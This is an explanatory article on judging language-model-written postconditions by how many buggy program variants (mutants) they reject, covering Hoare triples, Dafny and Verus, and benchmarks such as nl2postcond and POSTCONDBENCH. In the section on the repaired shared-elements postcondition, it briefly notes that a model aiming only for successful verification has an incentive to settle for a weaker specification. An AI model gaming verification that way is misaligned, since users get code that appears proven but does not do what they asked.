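# Scoring machine-generated postconditions by whether they reject wrong behaviour

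## Why can a verified program still do the wrong thing?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, a written description of what the program must do. Testing checks the program's results on chosen inputs, whereas a proof covers every input that the specification allows. But the proof shows only that the program meets the specification, so if the specification omits part of what the user wanted, a verified program can still return wrong results.

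*MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025), a paper on detecting weak specifications, cites a study by Fonseca and colleagues that found 16 faults in three formally verified distributed systems. Incorrect or incomplete specifications caused some of them. The problem is more pressing now that large language models write specifications as well as code, because somebody has to judge whether the specification captures the original English request. One way to judge is to test the specification against behaviour known to be wrong and measure how much of it the specification rejects.

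### Hoare triples and verifiers

A specification consists of two formal statements. The precondition defines which inputs the program must handle. The postcondition relates the program's inputs to its outputs and must hold whenever the program finishes. The guide to Verus, a verifier for programs written in Rust, illustrates both with a function that doubles an integer x three times to multiply it by eight. The function uses signed eight-bit integers, which range from −128 to 127, so the precondition restricts x to −16 ≤ x < 16. The postcondition is that the result equals 8x.

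In 1969 the computer scientist Tony Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced a compact notation for claims of this kind, which later writers named the Hoare triple. In its modern form it reads

{P} Q {R}

and means that if the precondition P is true before the program Q starts, the postcondition R will be true when Q completes. Where every input is allowed, P is simply "true".

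Because of the words "when Q completes", the triple makes no claim about runs that never end. Hoare's example divides x by y by repeated subtraction, leaving a quotient q and a remainder r, with the postcondition that x = r + y·q and that r is smaller than y. If y is zero, the program subtracts zero forever, and the triple still holds. Hoare therefore called the triple a necessary but not a sufficient condition for the program to be correct. Some verifiers also check termination. Koenig and Leino note in *A Guide to Dafny* that Dafny proves that code terminates, except in loops that the programmer has specially designated.

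Dafny is a programming language with a verifier built into its compiler. Verus adds similar features to Rust. In both, the programmer writes preconditions after the keyword `requires` and postconditions after `ensures`. The tool translates the claim that the code meets this specification into logical formulas and passes them to Z3, an automatic theorem prover. The compiler leaves the specification out of the finished program, so checking it doesn't slow the program down.

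The prover cannot follow a loop through an unknown number of passes, so someone has to supply a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the first pass and stays true after each one. Without a suitable invariant, verification can fail even when the program is correct. A failed run may only mean that the prover did not find a proof, so it is much less informative than a successful run, which proves that the program meets its specification.

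Even inside a verified program, a weak postcondition limits what Verus can prove about a function's callers. Verus checks each function separately, and when it checks a caller, it uses only the specification of the called function. If the multiplying function has no postcondition, Verus cannot confirm that an input of 10 gives 80, although the code does return 80.

### The postcondition that every program satisfies

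A specification can become too weak without anyone noticing, because weakening a postcondition never turns a valid Hoare triple into an invalid one. Under one of Hoare's rules of inference, if a program guarantees R, and R implies S, then the program also guarantees S. For example, a program that returns exactly 8x also satisfies "the result is even".

The weakest postcondition is `true`, which every statement implies. A method with `ensures true` satisfies its postcondition whatever it returns. Researchers call such a postcondition vacuous. According to the dafny-lang community's *Dafny Reference Manual*, a method with no `ensures` clause gets `ensures true` by default.

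A verifier still checks some properties of a program when the postcondition is vacuous. If the multiplying function has neither precondition nor postcondition, Verus still reports that its additions may overflow, and Dafny still tries to prove that it terminates. Passing these checks rules out certain kinds of failure, but it does not show that the program returns the right answer.

The postcondition `ensures true` is obviously useless as a specification. A postcondition that has real content but only partly describes the task is harder to catch, because it looks finished.

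### The shared-elements specification

A small example from the literature shows such a case, and several papers have returned to it. The source is MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises in which one task is to find the elements that two lists share. As Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, recounts, Misu and colleagues carried these exercises over to Dafny and had language models, among them OpenAI's GPT-4, write both a specification and a program for each. They kept the results in which the program verified against its own specification. For the shared elements, GPT-4 wrote the following (comments added):

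```
method SharedElements(a: array<int>, b: array<int>)
  returns (result: seq<int>)
  // Clause 1: nothing foreign in the result
  ensures forall x :: x in result ==>
    (InArray(a, x) && InArray(b, x))
  // Clause 2: nothing twice in the result
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |result| ==>
    result[i] != result[j]
```

The arrow `==>` means "implies", and `InArray(a, x)` is true when x occurs in the array a. Clause 1 requires every element of the result to occur in both input arrays. Clause 2 requires the result to contain no duplicates.

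The input arrays [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10] share the elements 4 and 5. The result [4, 5] satisfies both clauses. The result [6] violates clause 1, since 6 is missing from the second array, and [4, 4] violates clause 2. But the incomplete results [4] and [5] also satisfy both clauses, because the specification doesn't require shared elements to appear in the result. Lahiri (2026) points out in *Intent Formalization* that even the empty list satisfies the specification trivially, since it has no elements that could violate either clause.

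Amaral and colleagues demonstrate this with a working program. The verified Dafny code contains an `if` block that adds an element to the result when the element occurs in both arrays. When they delete that block, the program returns an empty list for every pair of arrays, and Dafny still verifies it.

Misu and colleagues reviewed their specifications by hand and sorted them into wrong, weak and strong. They labelled this one strong, and only an automatic check by Lahiri, which scored it 0.6 out of 1, revealed the flaw. The flaw is easy to miss because clause 1 gives only half of the definition of the shared elements, and a reader who knows what the method is for tends to read it as the whole definition.

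Changing `==>` to `<==>` ("if and only if") in clause 1 fixes the postcondition. The clause then requires an element to be in the result exactly when it is in both arrays. The table lists some possible results for the two arrays above and shows whether each postcondition accepts them.

| Result | Right answer? | `ensures true` | GPT-4's postcondition | Repaired postcondition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
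| [4, 5] | yes | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| [5, 4] | yes | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| [4] | no | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| [ ] | no | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| [4, 4] | no | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| [6] | no | accepts | rejects | rejects |

The stronger postcondition also requires a stronger proof. Amaral and colleagues note that Dafny can verify the original program against the repaired postcondition only with an additional loop invariant, which states that the result contains every shared element the loop has already passed. A person or model aiming only for successful verification therefore has an incentive to settle for the weaker postcondition.

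### Valid outputs and accepted outputs

For a given input, let V be the set of valid outputs, meaning those the user would regard as right, and let A be the set of outputs that the postcondition accepts. In the example, V is {[4, 5], [5, 4]}, since the task does not prescribe an order. GPT-4's postcondition accepts every list without repetitions whose elements all come from 4 and 5, so A has five members: the two valid lists, [4], [5], and the empty list.

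A postcondition is correct if, for every input the precondition allows, V lies inside A, so it never rejects a right result. It is complete if A lies inside V, so it never accepts a wrong one. If both hold, V and A are equal and the postcondition describes the task exactly. GPT-4's version is correct but incomplete. The vacuous postcondition is also correct, but it is as incomplete as possible because its A contains every possible output. At the other extreme, `ensures false` is trivially complete but useless, because it accepts nothing.

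Incorrect postconditions often come from misreading the request. *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023) discusses a Python exercise whose description doesn't specify what removing duplicates from a list means. The programmer wanted to remove every copy of any number that occurs more than once, so that [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] becomes [1, 3, 4]. One of GPT-4's postconditions required the output to have as many distinct values as the input. The input has four distinct values and the right output has three, so this postcondition rejects the right output. Another required every number in the output to occur exactly once in the input. This postcondition is correct, but it accepts the empty list for the same reason the shared-elements specification does.

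The exercise also shows that V comes from what the user wants, which the English text may not settle. Lahiri argues in the 2026 article that the user is the only authority on whether a specification is right. Benchmarks instead use a set of tests, or a program assumed to be correct (a reference implementation), as a stand-in for the user's wishes.

Lahiri uses "soundness" for accepting right behaviour and "completeness" for rejecting wrong behaviour, while some papers on Verus use the two words the other way round. Both usages are reasonable, since a postcondition seen as a certificate for programs is sound when it certifies no bad ones. Logicians also apply both words to verifiers, and call a verifier sound if it never accepts a false proof. From here on, "correctness" means that a postcondition accepts every right behaviour and "completeness" means that it rejects wrong behaviour, whichever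 words the original paper used.

### Why nobody just computes the right postcondition

The strongest postcondition of a program implies every other postcondition the program satisfies, and it describes exactly the outputs that the program can produce. If a reference implementation is available, its strongest postcondition would be the ideal to compare a candidate with. Endres and colleagues accept it as the natural target but do not use it because computing it is intractable. Loops are a large part of the difficulty, since one formula has to cover every possible number of passes.

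Even a computed strongest postcondition would not always be the right standard. A reference implementation of the shared-elements task might always return [4, 5] and never [5, 4]. Its strongest postcondition would then require that order, and a candidate that correctly allows both orders would be judged too weak.

Lahiri considers several other shortcuts in the 2024 paper and finds each inadequate. Verifying the candidate against the reference implementation doesn't catch vacuous postconditions, since `ensures true` passes, and a substantial candidate may fail only because an invariant is missing. Checking whether the candidate is logically equivalent to an expert's reference specification gives only a yes or a no. GPT-4's postcondition rules out many wrong results, but it would get the same "no" as `ensures true`. A third proposal is to check whether the postcondition, for a given test input,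 allows only the output that the test expects. This check also gives only a yes or a no, and the repaired shared-elements postcondition would fail it because it allows two orders.

Answering these objections requires a graded measure that does not need an exact description of V and can distinguish a nearly complete postcondition from an empty one.

### Borrowing from mutation testing

Software testers have faced a similar problem, because a program can pass a test suite that checks almost nothing. Mutation testing measures how thorough a suite is by adding faults to the program on purpose. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small fault, such as `<` changed to `<=` or a deleted statement. It then runs the suite on every mutant. The suite kills a mutant if at least one test fails. A mutant that survives points to behaviour the tests don't check, unless the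 change made no difference to what the program does. The suite's score is the share of mutants it kills.

The same procedure works with a postcondition in place of the test suite. The program without its `if` block is a mutant of the shared-elements program, and it survives GPT-4's postcondition. The repaired postcondition kills it, since an always-empty result contradicts the requirement that all shared elements appear. Endres and colleagues apply the procedure by running wrong programs on test inputs and evaluating the postcondition on the outputs. Amaral and colleagues use the Dafny verifier to check whether a mutated program still meets its specification. Lahiri creates an output mutant by altering a test's expected output directly, for example from [4, 5] to [4], so he needs no wrong program.

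In the notation of the two sets, and for a single input, let M be a finite collection of outputs outside V. The completeness score is the fraction of M that the postcondition rejects:

score = |M \ A| / |M|

where M \ A is the part of M that lies outside A. The formula makes sense only for a correct postcondition. Without that condition `ensures false` would reach a perfect score by rejecting everything, which is why Endres and colleagues, like Lahiri, establish correctness on the tests before they count any kills.

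An input usually has infinitely many wrong outputs, so M is always a selection of them. GPT-4's postcondition scores 1 if M consists of [6], [7] and [10], because it rejects all three, but 0 if M consists of [4], [5] and the empty list, because it accepts all three.

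## How is a Python postcondition scored against buggy programs?

Endres and colleagues get buggy programs by having a language model solve the same exercise hundreds of times and keeping the solutions that fail. They score a postcondition by counting how many of these programs it rejects. They call the task of turning an English description into a postcondition *nl2postcond*, and other researchers now also use the name for the method.

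In Python, the postcondition is an `assert` statement placed after the function has computed its result. When Python reaches the statement, it evaluates the condition and stops the program with an error if the condition is false. This check needs no verifier or loop invariants, but it covers only the inputs on which someone runs the function.

### Correctness on a set of tests

Each exercise has an English description, a reference implementation r, and a set T of test inputs. T needs no expected outputs, because running r on an input i gives the expected output r(i). This assumes that r always returns the same output for the same input. The model that writes the postcondition is never given T and is given r only in some experiments.

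Let eval(post, (i, o)) be the truth value of a postcondition post for input i and output o. The postcondition is test-set correct if

eval(post, (i, r(i))) = true for every i in T.

Proving this for every legal input requires a verifier and often manual work, so the score relies on the assumption that T represents the legal inputs well enough. The assumption fails badly when T covers too few cases. Suppose T contains only the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] from the duplicate-removal exercise, where the right answer is [1, 3, 4]. Then `assert return_list == [1, 3, 4]` is test-set correct, although it is false for nearly every other list.

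A model gives different answers to the same prompt, so the authors sample several postconditions per exercise and report a measure called accept@k. It is the probability that k postconditions, drawn at random from the m that the model wrote, include at least one that is test-set correct. If c of the m are correct, this comes to

accept@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With ten postconditions of which three are correct, accept@1 is 0.3, accept@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92, and accept@10 is 1. The larger values of k matter only to someone who can tell which of the k postconditions is correct. A benchmark can tell because it has a reference implementation, but a programmer who is still waiting for the code to be written cannot.

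The Python experiments used EvalPlus, a set of 164 short exercises with an average of 775 tests each. The exercises come from an older benchmark, HumanEval, which has far fewer tests. A manual check of 900 postconditions found only one exercise where the tests had let incorrect ones through, because of negative inputs. The problem affected 1.1% of the 900. With HumanEval's tests, 7% of GPT-4's successes at accept@10 would have been false. So on EvalPlus, at least, test-set correctness is a fair stand-in for correctness.

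### The bug-completeness score

For a postcondition that has passed the correctness check, let CM be a set of program mutants for the exercise, and let c(i) be the output of mutant c on input i. The authors define

bug-completeness-score(post, CM, T) = |{c ∈ CM : eval(post, (i, c(i))) = false for some i ∈ T}| / |CM|

A single violation on any test input kills the mutant. A postcondition with a score of 1 is bug-complete.

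The words "for some i" make the score more lenient than counting individual outputs would be. If a mutant returns wrong answers on 300 tests, a postcondition that accepts 299 of those answers still gets full credit for killing it. Even a bug-complete postcondition may therefore accept most of the mutants' wrong outputs.

For a set P of postconditions, the authors pool the kills of all the correct ones:

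bug-completeness-score(P, CM, T) = |⋃ {c ∈ CM : eval(post, (i, c(i))) = false for some i ∈ T}| / |CM|

where the union runs over the correct postconditions in P. The result is the same as joining them with "and" and scoring the combined statement, since a mutant violates the combination exactly when it violates one of the parts.

### The duplicate-removal exercise, scored by hand

The duplicate-removal exercise shows how the counting works. Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing Natural Language Intent into Program Specifications via Large Language Models*, the first version of the same paper, print the description in full, which also requires the remaining elements to keep their original order. GPT-4's correct postcondition, that every returned number occurs exactly once in the input, reads:

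```
# Clause A
assert all(numbers.count(i) == 1 for i in return_list)
```

In this example, the only test input is [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], and there are four buggy programs. The first keeps one copy of each number and returns [1, 2, 3, 4]. The second returns the list unchanged. The third always returns an empty list. The fourth has a loop that stops one position early, so it misses the 4 and returns [1, 3].

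Clause A accepts the right answer, since 1, 3 and 4 each occur once in the input. It rejects [1, 2, 3, 4] and [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] because both contain 2, which occurs twice in the input. It accepts [1, 3] and the empty list because neither contains 2. It kills two of the four mutants, so its score is 0.5.

What clause A lacks is the converse requirement, that every number occurring once in the input must be in the result:

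```
# Clause B
assert all(n in return_list for n in numbers
           if numbers.count(n) == 1)
```

Clause B alone is also correct and scores 0.5, but it kills the other two mutants. The table shows both clauses and their combination, and its last row adds another wrong output.

| Output for [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] | Clause A | Clause B | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 3, 4] (right) | accepts | accepts | accepts |
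| [1, 2, 3, 4] | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| [ ] | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| [1, 3] | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| [4, 3, 1] | accepts | accepts | accepts |

Together the clauses kill all four mutants, so the combination is bug-complete, but it is not complete. It accepts [4, 3, 1], which contains the right numbers in the wrong order, because neither clause checks order. It also accepts [1, 3, 3, 4], where the function has returned a number twice. Adding a fifth program that returned the right numbers backwards would lower the score from 1 to 0.8, with no change to the postcondition.

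GPT-4's incorrect postcondition requires the output to have as many distinct values as the input. Without the correctness check, it would score as well as clause A, because it rejects the empty list and [1, 3].

One line would close the remaining gaps:

```
assert return_list == [n for n in numbers
                       if numbers.count(n) == 1]
```

This postcondition accepts only the right answer, but its right-hand side is itself a solution to the exercise. Endres and colleagues noticed that models tend to write such reimplementations unless the prompt discourages them. A long postcondition that tries to specify the behaviour completely is more likely to contain a mistake, and a user who wants to check it has to read something as complicated as the program.

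### Where the buggy programs come from

The paper gives two reasons for not making mutants by small changes to the reference implementation, as conventional mutation tools do. Such mutants differ from the reference in only one or two places, whereas a real wrong program may differ from it much more. They also miss the subtle errors that people make when they build the solution differently, for example with a `while` loop instead of a `for` loop, or with other library functions. For example, the program that keeps one copy of each duplicate comes from a misreading of the description, and the programmer would probably have structured the whole function around that misreading.

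GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, was therefore asked for 200 solutions to each exercise, with the randomness of its answers set high. Only the solutions that failed the tests were kept. These are called natural mutants, because the model was trying to solve the exercise. Some exercises had few of them, so GPT-3.5 was asked for another 200 programs, this time with instructions to include an error. These are called seeded bugs.

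Every mutant in the set has failed at least one test, so there are no equivalent mutants to lower the score. But the rule works only if each input has one right output. In the shared-elements task, a program that returned the elements in a different order from the reference would count as buggy, and the repaired postcondition would lose a point for accepting it.

The last step removed near-duplicates, so that no two mutants of an exercise fail the same set of tests. This left between 4 and 233 mutants per exercise, with a median of 55. With four mutants, each kill changes the score by 0.25.

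The filter is stricter than the paper's earlier definition, which counts two mutants as distinct if they return different outputs on at least one test. The difference can change a score. In the duplicate-removal exercise, the program that keeps one copy of each number and the program that returns the list unchanged fail the same tests, those where a number repeats. The filter would therefore drop one of them, and clause A would go from two kills out of four to one out of three. A postcondition that only forbids repeated numbers in the result kills the second program but not the first, so its score would depend on which one the filter kept.

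The authors acknowledge that no set of mutants can represent every possible bug and that their measure depends on the range and quality of the bugs in the set. A later section ("Which wrong behaviours should a postcondition have to reject?") compares this source of mutants with others.

### Results on EvalPlus

The experiments date from 2023 and compare GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and StarChat, an openly available model with 16 billion parameters. Each model generated ten postconditions per exercise for each of four prompts, 19,680 in all. Every prompt required exactly one `assert` statement that uses only the function's inputs and its return value. The "base" prompt added no other requirements, while the "simple" prompt included an instruction to capture an aspect of the function's behaviour without reimplementing it. Each had two versions, one with only the English description and one that also included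 the reference code.

For example, one exercise asks for code that replaces single spaces in a text with underscores and runs of more than two spaces with one hyphen. With the base prompt, GPT-4 generated a postcondition that attempted to cover both rules in one statement but was incorrect. With the simple prompt, it generated one that checks only that the result contains no spaces, which is correct but doesn't specify what replaces them.

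The table gives the results for prompts with only the description. The scores are averages over the correct postconditions, from 0 to 1.

| Model and prompt | accept@1 | Score, natural mutants | Score, all mutants | Exercises with a bug-complete postcondition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, base | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 61.6% |
| GPT-4, simple | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5, base | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 42.1% |
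| GPT-3.5, simple | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 29.3% |
| StarChat, base | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 7.3% |
| StarChat, simple | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 6.7% |

With GPT-4, switching from the base prompt to the simple prompt raised the share of correct postconditions from 63% to 77% but cut the average score from 0.85 to 0.52. A vaguer statement is easier to get right but rules out less. If an incorrect postcondition counts as killing nothing, one attempt with the base prompt kills roughly 0.63 × 0.85, or 54%, of the mutants, against 40% with the simple prompt. These figures are approximate because the scores are averaged by exercise. They favour the base prompt, unless wrong postconditions also do harm by raising false alarms about good code.

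The gain in correctness was statistically significant across the models (p = 0.008). The loss in completeness was less certain. Endres and colleagues reported p = 0.06 for it in the first version of the paper, and StarChat showed no loss. StarChat's postconditions were weak under either prompt, so their completeness had little room to fall.

Adding the reference code to the prompt made no significant difference to correctness. It raised the average completeness score by about 5%, again with p = 0.06, which the authors attribute to more reimplementations. A correct reimplementation kills every mutant, so a high score may mean that the model understood the task or that it copied the reference code.

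All twelve combinations of model and prompt scored lower on the natural mutants than on the full set. For example, GPT-4 with the simple prompt and no reference code scored 0.40 on the natural mutants and 0.52 on the full set. Because the full set includes the natural mutants, the gap between natural and seeded bugs must be wider than the gap between these two scores. Models told to make an error apparently make fairly obvious ones. Endres and colleagues conclude that seeded faults may inflate the scores, but they keep them because unique natural mutants are harder to collect.

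### What kinds of postcondition kill mutants

To see where the scores come from, the authors labelled 900 of GPT-4's simple-prompt postconditions by the kinds of condition they contain. A third of them joined several conditions with "and", so one postcondition can have several labels.

| Kind of condition | Example | Share of postconditions | Average score (natural / all) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type check | the result is an integer | 47.4% | 0.14 / 0.27 |
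| Arithmetic bound | the result is at least 0 | 30.8% | 0.23 / 0.34 |
| Property of a container | the result is longer than the input | 27.0% | 0.45 / 0.57 |
| Arithmetic equality | the first element is twice the input | 17.5% | 0.82 / 0.89 |
| Implication | if the text has no "A", the result is false | 12.7% | 0.58 / 0.64 |
| Null check | the result is not `None` | 4.4% | 0.40 / 0.50 |

Type checks are the most common kind of postcondition and also the weakest. Postconditions with a type check killed 27% of the mutants on average, while those with an arithmetic equality killed 89%. The authors suggest this is because many of the function headers in the exercises already state the result type, so GPT-3.5 rarely wrote mutants that returned the wrong type. Type checks might do better on a different set of bugs.

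The averages are for whole postconditions, which can combine several conditions, so they probably overstate how many buggy programs some of the weaker kinds of condition reject. A check that the result is not `None` can by itself kill only programs that return `None`, yet postconditions with a null check killed half of the mutants. The other conditions joined to it must have killed many of those. The kind of condition had no clear relation to correctness, so a system choosing among several correct postconditions could prefer equalities to type checks with no obvious drawback.

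### Newer models on the same mutants

The study released its mutants, and later researchers have reused them. *SPECMIND* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2026) ran the original one-shot method with two newer models, giving them the reference code. Meta's Llama 4 Scout reached 73.3% correctness and 36.0% completeness, and GLM-4.7 only 46.0% and 12.4%. These completeness figures may not be comparable with GPT-4's 0.85, which leaves out incorrect postconditions. Still, there is no sign in these results that better language models alone have made the task easy.

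Le and colleagues got much better results when the model could revise its postcondition up to twelve times using feedback from the tests and mutants, reaching up to 99.4% correctness and 89.6% completeness with Llama 4 Scout. Because the mutants then guide the writing of the postcondition as well as its scoring, these figures measure something different from those obtained without feedback.

### Real bugs in Java

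A language model wrote every mutant in the EvalPlus experiment, and every exercise was a short, standalone function. To test whether postconditions also catch working programmers' mistakes, Endres and colleagues used Defects4J, a collection of 835 bugs from 17 Java projects. Each bug comes with the faulty code, the programmers' repair, tests that trigger the bug and tests of the surrounding code. The researchers used the 525 bugs they could reproduce with Java 8, and these bugs involved 840 changed functions.

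A postcondition catches a bug if it passes all the tests on the repaired function and fails at least one on the faulty function. This is the bug-completeness score with the repaired function as the reference and the faulty one as the only mutant. GPT-4 and StarChat each wrote ten postconditions per function with the simple prompt, once from the comments alone and once with the faulty code added.

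Real projects were much harder than the exercises. 32% of GPT-4's postconditions were correct when it had the comments alone, and 39% when it also had the code. Many did not compile. GPT-4 caught 35 of the 525 bugs from the comments alone and 47 when it also had the faulty code. Together, both models caught 64 bugs (12.2%) across the two prompts.

One of the 64 was in a function from Apache Commons CLI that breaks text into lines of a given width. It indented every line after the first by too much, so some lines came out too long. GPT-4 had only the comments, which give the width as the number of characters per line, and wrote:

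```
assert rVal.toString().lines()
  .allMatch(line -> line.length() <= width);
```

This postcondition describes the function very incompletely, since a function that returned no text would satisfy it. It caught the bug because the bug happened to violate its only requirement. In another case, the postcondition required only that the returned value be at least zero. On EvalPlus, postconditions with such bounds killed only a third of the mutants. A postcondition with a low completeness score can therefore still be useful if it covers the behaviour that the bug breaks.

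The postconditions were also compared with TOGA, a neural system that predicts what a given test should expect. Together the two methods caught 101 bugs, of which 59 were caught only by the postconditions, 37 only by TOGA and 5 by both. TOGA mostly caught functions that wrongly threw an exception or failed to throw one. The postconditions missed most of those because they describe only the result of a normal return. The comparison isn't quite even, because the postconditions ran on tests already known to trigger the bug, while TOGA had to rely on automatically generated tests. For 52 of the 64 bugs that the postconditions caught, none of the generated tests reached the faulty code.

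Daikon, an older tool that infers postconditions from program runs, did far worse on the same 101 bugs. It found conditions for 78 of them, but only three conditions separated the faulty code from the repaired code, and two of those were incorrect. For one function, Daikon inferred that the result is always close to 1.0 or 1.5 because the tests produced no other values, although the repaired function can return many others.

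Results on Defects4J give the method some independent support, because they show that postconditions a model writes from ordinary comments can reject faults that programmers made, not just bugs generated by the same model family. The postconditions may not be entirely original, however, since both benchmarks are in StarChat's training data and possibly in that of the OpenAI models. The authors reply that neither benchmark contains postconditions, but a model may still remember the repaired code.

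But the Java experiment could not show whether postconditions with higher scores catch more real bugs, because there were no mutant sets for the Java functions. Zhang and Zhai (2026), in *POSTCONDBENCH*, make a related complaint that the completeness measure had been tried only on small standalone Python programs. They apply it to methods from real Python and Java projects, and count a postcondition set as complete only if it kills every mutant.

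## How well do postconditions written for real Python and Java methods score?

Postconditions for real Python and Java methods score much lower than those for short exercises, at least when a set of postconditions must kill every mutant to count as complete. Zhang and Zhai tested five language models, all released in 2025, on 420 methods from 121 open-source projects, half in Python and half in Java. GPT-5 did best, but only 25.5% of its attempts were both correct and complete. With five attempts per method, it succeeded at least once for 44.6% of the methods. On the EvalPlus exercises, the much older GPT-4 wrote a bug-complete postcondition for 61.6%, although it had ten attempts at each.

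A method in a real project often changes the object it belongs to, so its postcondition may have to compare the object before and after the call. A plain `assert` at the end of the function cannot do this unless someone has saved the old values. For Java, the benchmark therefore uses the Java Modeling Language (JML), in which conditions are written in special comments and `\old(e)` stands for the value of `e` before the call. For Python, it uses icontract, a library that checks conditions at each call and can store earlier values. A model writes several postconditions per method, and all of them must hold.

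### Choosing methods with thorough tests

Postconditions again count as correct if they hold on a set of tests, here the project's own. Zhang and Zhai started with 10,000 popular GitHub repositories and used a language model to repair the configuration files until the tests ran. This worked for 941 repositories. From these, they kept methods with a comment of more than 15 English words and either at least 15 lines of code or several branches. The tests also had to run at least 90% of the method's lines.

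In the final selection, the tests run 99% of the lines on average. But there are only about 27 tests per Python method and 40 per Java method, compared with 775 per exercise in EvalPlus. A test can run every line and still try only a few of the values that matter, so more incorrect postconditions may pass here than on EvalPlus. Zhang and Zhai concede that this can make the correctness figures too high.

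### Mutants and the scoring rule

Some mutants come from conventional mutation operators, which make changes such as replacing the returned value with `None`, altering a condition or deleting a call. There are 11 kinds of operator for each language. GPT-4o-mini writes the other mutants. It is given the method with one line hidden, always a condition, a loop header or a method call, and writes a faulty replacement for that line.

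The benchmark discards mutants that pass all the tests. It also discards those that throw an exception where the original returns normally, because a postcondition applies only to normal returns. At least five mutants remain for each method, with an average of 26.6 in Python and 21.9 in Java.

For a method m and a set p of postconditions, running the tests gives one of three values:

- eval(m, p) = 1 if all tests pass and all postconditions hold
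- eval(m, p) = 0 if the run violates any postcondition
- eval(m, p) = −1 if the run fails for another reason

The set is correct if eval(m, p) = 1. It is complete if it is correct and eval(b, p) = 0 for every mutant b.

The value −1 is needed because every mutant fails at least one test. Without it, a mutant that fails a test but satisfies all the postconditions would look the same as one the postconditions reject. A postcondition that crashes, for example by reading a field of a missing object, also gives −1 and kills no mutants.

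A set of postconditions that kills 24 of 25 mutants gets no more credit than a vacuous one. If a set had a 95% chance of killing each of 24 mutants, independently of the others, it would kill them all 29% of the time. The completeness figures below therefore can't be compared with the average kill fractions from EvalPlus.

### Results for five models

The table averages over both languages and three kinds of prompt. The columns for five attempts give the chance that at least one of the five sets qualifies.

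| Model | Correct, one attempt | Complete, one attempt | Complete as a share of correct | Correct, five attempts | Complete, five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.483 | 0.255 | 0.529 | 0.802 | 0.446 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.629 | 0.207 | 0.329 | 0.822 | 0.292 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.214 | 0.094 | 0.441 | 0.395 | 0.144 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.118 | 0.055 | 0.466 | 0.229 | 0.093 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.110 | 0.044 | 0.401 | 0.204 | 0.064 |

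Claude Sonnet 4.5's postconditions were correct more often than GPT-5's but complete less often, a reversal examined in a later section ("How do the counting rules change which postcondition counts as strong?"). Four more attempts raised GPT-5's completeness by 0.19 but Claude's by less than 0.09, apparently because Claude's attempts at the same method tend to have the same gaps.

Python was much harder than Java. GPT-5's best completeness was 17% in Python and 43% in Java. Part of the difference may come from icontract, since Qwen3-32B almost never wrote a correct set of postconditions in Python but did so in roughly a quarter of its Java attempts.

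The three kinds of prompt gave the model the method's comment, its code, or both. GPT-5's postcondition sets were complete in 17.7% of attempts and Claude's in 15.0% when the prompt contained only the comment. The figures rose to 29.0% and 23.4% with only the code, and adding the comment to the code raised them by less than one percentage point. Part of the gain from seeing the code may come from copying the reference code, as on EvalPlus. In practice, the code may contain the bug that the postcondition should catch, so the comment-only figures are more relevant to someone who wants to check code against a description.

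Longer methods were harder. When Claude saw only the code, its sets were complete in 38.8% of attempts for methods under 20 lines, 20.6% for methods of 20 to 39 lines and 7.6% for anything longer.

Methods that depend on the rest of the repository also scored lower. Zhang and Zhai call a method standalone if it runs with only built-in types and standard libraries. Averaged over all models and prompts, completeness was 9.0% for standalone Python methods and 3.5% for the others. In Java, the figures were 31.6% and 18.8%. The differences in correctness were proportionally smaller. The analysis treats length and dependencies separately, so the lower scores may be partly due to length.

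### Why sets were incorrect

Zhang and Zhai inspected 50 incorrect sets from GPT-5 and Claude. The model misused the notation in 54% of them. More than half of the Java cases involved `\old`, typically with a variable that does not exist until after the call.

In another 34%, the postcondition required something that neither the code nor the comment supports. For example, one Java method reads a whole number of a given length from binary data and, according to its comment, doesn't handle signed values. Claude's postcondition therefore required the result to be at least zero. But the comment means only that the method doesn't treat the sign bit specially, so the result can be negative. The remaining 12% had mismatched brackets or tried to read from missing objects.

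Because so many errors concerned notation, the researchers added a short guide to icontract or JML, with examples, to the prompt that contains both code and comment. GPT-5's correctness rose from 0.520 to 0.767 and its completeness from 0.298 to 0.400. Claude reached 0.814 for correctness and 0.283 for completeness. The paper compares these scores with Claude's averages over all three kinds of prompt, 0.629 and 0.207. Claude's scores on the same prompt without the guide were 0.650 and 0.237, so its gain is smaller than the paper suggests.

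With the guide, the share of correct sets that were also complete fell from 57% to 52% for GPT-5 and from 36% to 35% for Claude. Unfamiliar notation therefore explains many of the incorrect sets, but not why correct sets are often incomplete.

### Which behaviours correct sets leave open

The researchers also examined 50 cases in which a correct set of postconditions from GPT-5 or Claude let a mutant survive. In 78% of them, the set constrained the returned value too weakly, for example by checking its type, a rough range or a special case but not the main computation. This happened with simple results too. In 34% of all the cases, the value was a single number or something similarly simple.

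One example is a Python function that calculates the distance between two points, x and y. It adds up the squared differences between their coordinates and takes the square root. The mutant starts the sum at 1 instead of 0. Claude wrote three postconditions:

```
@icontract.ensure(lambda result:
    isinstance(result, float))
@icontract.ensure(lambda result: result >= 0)
@icontract.ensure(lambda result, x, y:
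    (result == 0) == (x == y))
```

For the points (0, 0) and (3, 4), the correct distance is 5, but the mutant returns √26, or about 5.1. The mutant survives because this value is a `float`, is not negative, and is not zero, as the third condition requires for two different points. GPT-5's set also recalculates the distance and requires the result to match within rounding error, so it rejects 5.1.

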